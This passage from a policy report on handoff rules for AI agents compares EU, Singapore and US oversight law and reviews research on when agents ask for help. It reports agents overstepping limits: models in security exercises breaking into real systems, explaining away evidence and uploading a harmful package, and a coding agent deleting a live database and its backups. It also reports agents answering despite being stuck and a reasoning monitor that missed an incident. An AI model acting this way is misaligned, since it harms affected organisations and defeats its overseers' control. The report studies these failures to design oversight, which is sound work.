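| 11:30: the owner accepts | A user who takes over answers as the driver, but not for a crash that the car had already made unavoidable | The owner answers for the payment as described; the developer answers for anything the request left out or got wrong |

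The two columns differ most when nobody replies. A car can reasonably pass responsibility to a silent user because it has been checking that they are in the seat and available. The agent may have no confirmation that its message arrived, and nothing dangerous happens if it does not pay. The owner might still bear some of the loss from a missed order, particularly if they opened the request and ignored it.

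An owner who accepts an agent's request should take on responsibility only for what they could judge from that request. If the agent asks the owner to approve a payment to a supplier, but doesn't mention that it noticed the supplier's bank details had changed that morning, the owner has agreed only to pay the supplier and should not be responsible if the money goes to someone else.

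## What does current law require of people who oversee AI agents?

The European Union's main rules on human oversight of AI, Articles 14 and 26 of its AI Act, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They will require organisations to put competent people in charge of high-risk systems and give those people a way to stop the systems. Neither article sets a deadline for an overseer to respond or, except for biometric identification, specifies what should happen if nobody responds. Singapore's guidance on agents includes a default for requests that cannot reach a supervisor, but the guidance is not binding. Two California bills that would have required human approval of AI in infrastructure stalled in 2026.

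### What the provider must build

The AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 14 deals mainly with the provider. Under the July 2026 text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

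As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias, or over-reliance on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

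The stop procedure is the closest of these to a handoff rule, but a person has to start it. Article 14 does not require the system to alert the overseer, so an overseer who has noticed nothing has no reason to stop it. The article also does not define "safe state", and stopping a device such as an insulin pump is not always safe. The power to reverse an output is more useful with a system that makes recommendations than with an agent that has already sent an email.

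The provision on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, so a provider does not have to show that overseers catch errors. A developer could probably argue that a warning beside each approval request was enough, even if users then approved most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did.

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

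### What the deployer must arrange

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately.

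These duties begin when the organisation discovers a problem, not when the system requests human intervention. The only deadline set in hours applies when police search recorded biometric data for a suspect. They must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. This limit does not apply to the authority's decision. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the related personal data.

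Suppose a recruitment agency uses an AI agent that ranks applicants and emails rejections. At 18:00 the agent sends a recruiter 40 rejections to approve, but the recruiter has gone home. The agency may have complied with Article 26 by training the recruiter and giving them authority to overrule the agent. Neither article specifies whether the agent should wait until morning, contact a colleague or send the emails.

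Companies may also have little evidence of who is overseeing what. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. A chart can show that the recruiter is responsible for oversight, but not that anybody was available at 18:00.

### Which agents count as high-risk

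The Act classifies an agent as high-risk only if it meets one of two tests for AI systems. A system meets the first if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It meets the second if its purpose is among the sensitive uses in Annex III, which, according to the National Law Review, include uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task in one of these fields may be exempt, but not if it profiles people.

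According to IAPP, classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose and how an organisation actually uses it. IAPP contrasts a tool that answers employees' general questions with one that ranks job applicants or routes insurance claims. A Dot that requests a refund on a television is almost certainly not high-risk. If a shop owner tells the same agent to rank job applicants, it probably becomes high-risk, and the owner may take on the provider's duties under Article 25 by changing the product's purpose.

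Someone who uses an agent only for personal errands is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not cover most of what Dots and Muse do for consumers.

The 2026 amendments also clarified that software used solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance is not normally a safety component, but a component whose failure endangers people or property still is (Council of the EU, 2026). The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification (Paul, Weiss, *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*).

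Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside Article 14, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the Council's text, the rules were postponed because standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce them were not ready on time.

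A system already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that sells a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements, though developers update agents so often that the exemption may not last. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

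The EU AI Act already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems, including overseers. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

### Automated decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is already binding and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22, in its 2016 wording, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include recruitment without human intervention.

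An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the recruitment example, the rejected applicant would start the handoff to a human after the agent had sent the email.

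Article 12 of the GDPR also requires the organisation to tell the applicant within one month what it has done about the request, though it can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. That is reasonable for reconsidering a job application but too slow to stop an agent that is still sending rejections.

An organization cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who merely clicks "approve". Guidelines from European data protection authorities say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

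Article 22 of the GDPR protects the people a decision affects, so it does not normally help a user whose agent deletes files or overspends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify when organisations may automate decisions. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, has since published a note on agents, adding to commentary from its British and Spanish counterparts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

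### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's advice is closer to a handoff rule because it deals specifically with agents. The digital development ministry (MDDI) launched this advice as a framework in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

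The expanded May 2026 version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

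IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. A reviewer might edit a complex plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and might have to write a justification before deciding on a high-risk action. Tencent's coding agent, one of the framework's examples, explains complicated commands in plain language. Its permission to edit files lasts for one session, and a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has permanently allowed similar ones.

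Under the framework's clearest default, the organisation should deny an action if human supervisors are unreachable or if the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. In the recruitment example, the agent would hold the 40 rejections overnight. But the recommendation sets no time limit after which a silent supervisor counts as unreachable, so each organisation has to choose its own.

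To check whether oversight works, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to review them. A low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, though a reliable agent would also have few actions rejected. Very short reviews may indicate fatigue or automation bias.

In another of IMDA's examples, most of the human decision-making happens before the agent starts work. Each month, a human resources director authorises a payroll agent built by the company Terminal 3 to use particular employee records and sets a maximum for the bank transfer. Hardware then blocks any action outside those limits, even if nobody is watching.

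### Standards work in the United States

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which imposes no requirements. The initiative has three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on security and identity.

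None of the three parts directly covers handoffs, but the work on identity could help with records. If the agent in Fortune's story of the unwanted shirt had carried proof of who authorised it and for what, the retailer could have checked it before taking the order.

### State laws and bills

American states have been far more active than NIST, though mostly on other subjects. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reports that they considered 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies' use of AI, and it treats agents as an emerging question. Legislators are willing to write precise times into rules for AI products. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), a California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind some users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

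Montana came close to enacting a handoff rule for infrastructure. An earlier version of its 2025 law, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, would have required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The binding text, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the deployer develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The deployer has to do this "after deploying the system", although it would make more sense to plan for failures beforehand. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a similar proposal, would also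 require risk management policies.

California's SB 833 was much stricter. It would have applied to state agencies that use AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems. Under the latest text in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), a person would have had to monitor the system in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. Each agency would have had to name at least one employee to administer this oversight and train them every year.

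If an AI system adjusted a state agency's water pumps every ten seconds, its overseer would have to approve 360 actions an hour, and the evidence from coding agents suggests that few people would read every request. The bill allowed the agency to review the system's actions periodically after the fact instead, if the overseers decided that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system. The approval requirement had no intermediate option, such as requiring approval only for unusually large changes in flow.

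The state Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). But a committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, six weeks after its deadline for agencies to comply.

Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had already tried again with a bill on electricity and gas companies, as DiFeliciantonio reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (2026). That bill, SB 1011, would have directed the state's utilities regulator to write standards for human review and approval. An earlier version required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and the authority to reject the AI's output without penalty. It also barred their employer from setting performance targets or designing the work in a way that made rejection impractical.

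The May version in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) appears to replace those conditions with a duty to employ as many staff as the regulator decides are needed for "meaningful" review. The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on 28 May. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters of either bill would have to introduce a new bill.

### The rules compared

The table compares these measures against the eight elements of a handoff rule. It omits NIST's initiative, which set no requirements at launch, and the two stalled or pending bills that left the details to regulators or companies.

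| Element | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Articles 12 and 22 | Singapore's framework | California SB 833 | Montana law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, but not applicable until 2027–28 | Binding now | Voluntary | Proposed, not passed | Binding now |
| Trigger | The overseer decides to intervene | The affected person asks | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual action, or a user's limit | Any plan or action, with an exception | None |
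| Signal | Suitable interface; no particular alert | None | Short request that makes the risk clear | None | None |
| Time allowance | None for the overseer | One month for the organisation, extendable | None | None | None |
| Readiness check | Competence and training, not presence | None | Training and audits | Annual training | None |
| Default action | None, except for biometric identification | None | Deny if supervisors are unreachable | No action before approval, unless the exception applies | None |
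| Confirmation | Two people, for biometric identification | None | Approve, reject or edit; sometimes a written reason | Human approval | None |
| Record | Logs, normally for at least six months | None specific to the review | Logs that nobody can delete | Annual assessment | Risk management policy |
| Responsibility | Duties for provider and deployer | The organisation using the data | Organisations should allocate it | State agency and named staff | Deployer |

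The AI Act column covers the two articles, which technical standards will supplement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which could still add a required response time or a readiness check.

Current measures cover the overseer's qualifications in more detail than their availability when needed. Regulation 157, by contrast, leaves driving licences to national law and requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available.

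### Do these duties assume too much of people?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green argues that agencies should instead have to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

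Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make a related argument in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They say lawmakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a person to compensate for an algorithm's weakness, as if the two would simply combine their strengths. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", a format that goes back to Paul Fitts. But a person and a machine working together create problems that neither would have alone, such as automation bias and badly timed handoffs. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide what the person is there to do, and then regulate the whole system so that the person can do it.

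The purpose matters because a person who is good at one oversight job may be very bad at another. The recruiter could give a rejected applicant a fair hearing a week later, which is roughly what the GDPR requires, but might struggle to spot one wrongly rejected applicant among 40 at the end of the day.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the better a system works, the less reliably people supervise it, which is much the same point UNECE makes about assisted driving. The essay overstates its case when it says Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems, since Article 14 mentions automation bias, but its claim that Article 14 doesn't seriously address them is fair. A researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying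 about the AI once somebody is checking it.

The main reply is that a law covering exam marking, credit scoring and border control has to be general. The essay accepts this. A response time that suited a bank would be wrong for a power station, so the figures can be left to technical standards. Aviation already works this way, since the FAA's circular supplies the reaction times that the autopilot rule does not specify. The AI Act's 2026 amendments also allow the Commission to limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where certain product laws already give equivalent protection. A manufacturer of insulin pumps might then follow medical rules alone.

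This reply is convincing for products that belong to an established field. It is weaker for general-purpose agents, because an agent that both books travel and screens job applicants has no single industry whose engineers have studied its failures. The aviation comparison also depends on having standards that specify details such as response times and default actions. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards were late, and if the standards omit those details, developers will have to choose their own.

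The AI Office could settle some of these details case by case. This Commission body supervises many agents whose developer also makes the underlying model, and under the 2026 amendments it can make a company's promises binding during an investigation. If a developer made a binding promise that its recruitment agent would hold every rejection until a recruiter answered, the AI Office could fine the developer for breaking it. But the promise would bind only that developer, and the AI Office could not use this power to enforce Article 14 before the article applies.

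## Can an AI agent tell when it needs a person, and can it stop safely?

AI agents often fail to notice that they need a person, and many of the questions they do ask are unnecessary. They can usually stop more easily than a car can, unless they are partway through a series of linked changes. Under Regulation 157, manufacturers must prove before approval that a car can recognise when it must hand over and can stop by itself if the driver does nothing, but general-purpose agents face no comparable test.

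### Missed and needless requests

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how agents fail to ask for help when they need it and ask when they don't. They took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models can usually solve, and removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question concerned one of the missing facts.

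| Model | Missing facts it never asked about: database tasks | Programming tasks | Questions that matched no missing fact: database tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 77% | 45% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 73% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 65% | 46% | 74% |

With all the facts supplied, the models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks. When they had to ask for missing facts, the best result was 39% on database tasks and 9% on programming tasks. Some of the questions that matched no missing fact may still have been sensible, so the last two columns probably overstate the number of needless questions.

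When OpenAI's models failed, they mostly had not detected that anything was missing. Claude often had, but in 45% of one class of its failures it submitted an answer even though it had written in its reasoning that it was stuck. A law requiring agents to call a person whenever they registered uncertainty would therefore catch many of Claude's failures but few of those by OpenAI's models.

Developers also could not solve the problem by making agents ask everything at the start, because most gaps came to light only once the work had begun. When Claude had only the description of a database task, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

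*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a file label that contradicted the official register, so that the model should act in one and hold back in the other. On average, the models acted in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have, but held back in only 59.1% of the tasks where they should have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

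Potential damage did not make the agents more careful. In the cases that called for restraint, they refused or asked for clarification about as often when the task would change something (63%) as when it only required a report (62%). When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. In 17.8% of the cases that called for restraint, the agent held back without saying so. This is a default action without a signal, and a user would see only that nothing had happened.

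Vague instructions produce a similar pattern. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code project, and varied how clearly the instructions identified the target. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Telling them that the job was on a shared live system, where nobody could undo a mistake, barely reduced how often they acted. Ji and colleagues had switched off the agents' approval requests, so the figures measure the agents' own judgement, not the safety of the finished products.

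### Are newer models better at asking?

Newer models are better at asking for clarification when they should. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested this and found an average score of 24.2%. Twelve older models scored under 10%, but the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. The behaviour can be fragile, as one older Claude model that scored 66.9% did worse after almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit.

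Training also helps. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and practice on database tasks also improved its results in programming. Poor judgement about when to ask may therefore come from a lack of training that developers can fix.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, scored questions on their quality as well as their number. They gave each question a penalty of 1 + e + w, where e measures how hard the question is to read and w how avoidable it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but proposing a replacement product is not, because only the customer can approve it.

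In simulated customer-service conversations, limiting eight models to between one and three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from each unit of the user's attention as any other model, and how often a model asked did not predict how much it gained. A regulator that counted questions would therefore learn little about whether an agent asks well. The limit did not apply to confirmations that company policy required. That exemption matters because an agent that had used up its questions went ahead without asking, which is tolerable when choosing milk for a customer but not when deleting their account.

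*From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which tested agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers, is less encouraging. Agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similarly worded facts that would make no difference. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of replies from real people left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. The studies by Trinh and colleagues and by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues both used simulated people, so they probably overstate how much an agent gains by asking.

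### How often deployed agents pause

Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it. The finding comes from a sample of about 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but requests for clarification increased faster. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

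The agent paused to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to ask for approval before an action in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In some of the 32%, the agent probably should have asked for the information the user had to volunteer.

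Anthropic acknowledges that these figures do not show whether the agent paused at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons. The figures also depend on users being there to interrupt. If an agent working overnight guesses wrongly when it should have asked, no interruption is recorded.

### Beyond the operating domain

A car can check much of its operating domain with sensors and a map, but an AI agent often has only written instructions that define the limits of its domain, and these can be wrong.

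In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They were therefore outside their operating domain from the moment they reached the internet. As evidence of this accumulated, they mostly explained it away or carried on.

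Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, could recognise that evidence. When Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the exercise, the model's reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

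Anthropic then replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a limit stated once at the start would probably have had little effect by the end.

A trigger achieves little if the agent has nobody to call and no permitted way to stop, and some of the models also had no clear way to give up. In one incident, the target machine shut down on schedule, and the model went looking for it on the internet. In later replays, Anthropic told this model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. In replays from a later point, when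 the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. In the fourth incident, a model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But a configuration error cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised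 actions.

### Triggers outside the model

An agent that can recognise a boundary may still miss it while working on a task, so a handoff rule cannot rely on the agent's judgement alone. Regulation 157 also has triggers that do not depend on the system's judgement, such as the driver unbuckling the seat belt.

An outside trigger can be simple. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models solving logic problems tended to answer before they had gathered enough information. Results improved when the researchers added a rule that rejected any answer until the model had asked a minimum number of questions. They attributed the improvement to this outside correction, not to the models' own judgment of when they had enough information.

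Other triggers use a second AI system to review the agent's actions, as OpenAI does with Codex. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports from early data that its reviewing system interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. That figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the system misses.

Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. A classifier that looks for cyber attacks would have blocked all three, and the screening software in Claude Code would have blocked two. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. An outside trigger should therefore depend on what the agent is doing and where, not on the agent's explanation. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents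 would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Outside triggers enforce limits well if people can specify them in advance, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted systems. They are much worse at detecting when an agent is missing a fact it needs. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong branch of a project may be using a permitted command in a permitted place, and only the agent or its user could realise that the instruction was ambiguous.

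### What a stop can still save

How much a late request costs depends on what the agent has already done.

| Type of action | Example | Cost of stopping beforehand | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Drafting an email | Usually only time | Edit or delete the draft |
| Reversible | Changing a file that has a backup | A delay | Restore the earlier version |
| Compensable | Buying something | A delay, perhaps a higher price | Return it for a refund, perhaps at a cost |
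| Irreversible | Publishing a secret | A delay | Limit the damage, for example by changing a leaked password |

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting a database is normally reversible if the company has backups, but an agent that can reach the backups can make the loss permanent by deleting them too. According to Ji and colleagues, this reportedly happened at PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses relied on. A coding agent was working on a test version of the system when it deleted the live database and its backups.

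Publishing is hard to reverse even when people react quickly. During the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that handing over to a person is most useful before the agent commits to anything, and becomes less useful as side effects accumulate. Waiting may show that the agent doesn't need help, but its next step may be irreversible. The paper argues that an uncertainty estimate should be judged partly on its "earliness", meaning whether it triggers while recovery is still possible. If a regulator counted only whether an agent eventually asked for help, an agent that asked after sending a payment would score as well as one that asked before.

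### Pausing partway through

A car needs time and distance to stop, and it may then be standing in a lane of traffic. An AI agent can stop between actions, save its work and continue the next day. When the remaining actions can wait, as with a half-written report, pausing is a safer default than any option available to a car.

Stopping to ask is a poor default in the middle of linked changes. Liu and colleagues describe an instruction to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check that a seat was available before cancelling anything. In one of their tests, seven models cancelled a flight and only then flagged that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping was correct by that point, but it left the user without a flight.

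Business software creates the same problem on a larger scale. If an agent pauses halfway through moving a shop's customer records to a new system, staff may update some customers in the old system and others in the new one. The longer the pause lasts, the harder the two are to reconcile. Database programmers avoid this with transactions, which apply a whole group of changes or none of them. An agent that deals with an airline, a bank and an email account usually can't do that, because no single system controls all three.

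An agent therefore needs to identify its safe states before it starts. In the flight example, it can wait safely before the cancellation and after the new booking, but not in between. So the best time to call a person may be several steps before the difficult one.

### Long tasks and shared overseers

Agents are taking on longer jobs, so the person they call may have more to catch up on. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

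A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 27 hours, and the user may have been absent for the whole run. The agent may work much faster than a person, so the run itself may be much shorter than 27 hours.

Agents may also do worse at everyday work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derives from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, agents at work will need help much sooner than METR's figures suggest.

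Models that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily better at judging when to ask a person for help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the ability to do a task was almost unrelated to the ability to recognise when not to attempt it.

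The person who answers then has to reconstruct what happened. The Mythos 5 run contained almost 1,900 actions, and reading them at ten seconds each would take an overseer more than five hours. A summary would be quicker to read, but Mythos 5's own summary would probably have described the real internet as a simulation. Its answers about possible harm also changed abruptly when the system condensed its earlier work to save space. An overseer would need at least some information directly from the log, such as which outside systems the agent had contacted.

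The delay gets worse when several agents share an overseer. Suppose each agent needs help once an hour on average, and the overseer takes five minutes to deal with a request. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average wait before the overseer starts on a request is

a / (s(s − a)) hours,

where a is the number of requests that arrive per hour and s is the number the overseer can handle per hour, here 12. The model assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take longer than others.

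| Agents | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 4 minutes |
| 10 | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 55 minutes |
| 12 or more | The queue keeps growing |

These numbers are invented, but they show how suddenly a workable arrangement can fail. Five minutes is also optimistic for handling a request that comes after hours of unattended work. If each request took ten minutes, the average wait with five agents would rise from about 4 minutes to 50. An agent could safely wait that long while drafting an email, but not halfway through moving the shop's customer records.

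## What could a handoff rule for AI agents contain?

The rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices offer a usable starting point for each of the eight elements of a handoff rule, though most would need changes to suit AI agents. The time allowance needs the largest change, because Regulation 157 can give every driver at least ten seconds, but the time an agent should allow depends on how soon its pause would cause harm.

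Interface's brief on agents and the British Automated Vehicles Act comes close to proposing such a rule. It suggests that agents could have "handoff" points, such as prompts or override features, which return responsibility to a user who is able and required to intervene. But it does not specify what an agent's equivalent of a car's takeover alert should be. The sample clauses below illustrate possible answers. They do not come from Interface, a bill or an existing law, and a real statute would also need definitions and exceptions.

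### Trigger

Under Regulation 157, a manufacturer declares in advance which situations will trigger a request for the driver to take over, and some triggers, such as an unbuckled seat belt, do not depend on the system's assessment of the situation. An agent law could keep both features, but it would have to list actions instead of road conditions. Software outside the agent can easily detect a payment above a limit or an attempt to delete a backup, but it can't easily detect that the agent is missing a fact, which agents often fail to notice too. Graded wording like that of Regulation 171 would allow a strict duty for listed actions and a softer one for recognising uncertainty.

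> *Illustrative clause:* The developer shall list the types of action that require a person's decision, including any irreversible action that could cause serious harm, and shall enforce the list with software the agent cannot alter. The agent shall aim to recognise other situations in which it lacks information it needs.

The threshold of serious harm matters because routine actions, such as sending an ordinary email, can also be irreversible. If the list covered every irreversible action, an agent that handled email would ask for approval before sending each message, and its user would probably start approving requests without thinking.

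### Signal

Hospital alarms are the best model for reaching a person who is somewhere else. In a distributed alarm system, each part confirms that it has passed the alarm on, and a broken link sets off an alarm of its own. That requirement could apply to agents almost unchanged. UNECE Regulation 157 also requires the car to check itself for failures at all times, and the driver must not be able to switch the system on when it can no longer meet the regulation. An agent could similarly test its connection to the user's phone before it starts a task that might need a handoff.

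The content of the signal needs more changes, because an agent's request has to explain more than an alarm does. A nurse who reads "low blood oxygen" on a monitor already knows the patient, but an agent's owner may have forgotten the task or never have known how it works. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also requires that disabled users be able to perceive a transition demand. For an agent, this might mean a request that works with a screen reader.

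> *Illustrative clause:* The agent shall not treat a request as delivered until the recipient's device confirms delivery. The request shall state the proposed action, why the agent is asking, the deadline and what the agent will do if nobody answers.

### Time allowance

The ten seconds in Regulation 157 suit one task, in which a person already in the driving seat takes the wheel. An AI agent might ask its user in a single afternoon about a discount that ends in five minutes, a contract due on Friday and a half-moved database. If a law set a minimum wait of one hour, the user would lose the discount, but a minimum of one minute would give them no real chance to answer the question about the database.

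The British requirement that the period be "long enough" for the user to prepare and take control transfers better, because it specifies a result. A regulator would still need a way to work out what is long enough for a particular task. One condition that an agent could check before it pauses is:

notice time + time to understand + time to decide + time to reverse ≤ safe waiting time

The safe waiting time is how long the agent can stay paused before serious harm begins. It plays the same role as the speed at which harm develops, which helps set the priority of a medical alarm. The sum includes the time needed to undo the agent's work because the person may say no, and the agent must then undo it before the harm begins. The person may also say yes, so if finishing the work would take longer than undoing it, the sum should use the finishing time instead.

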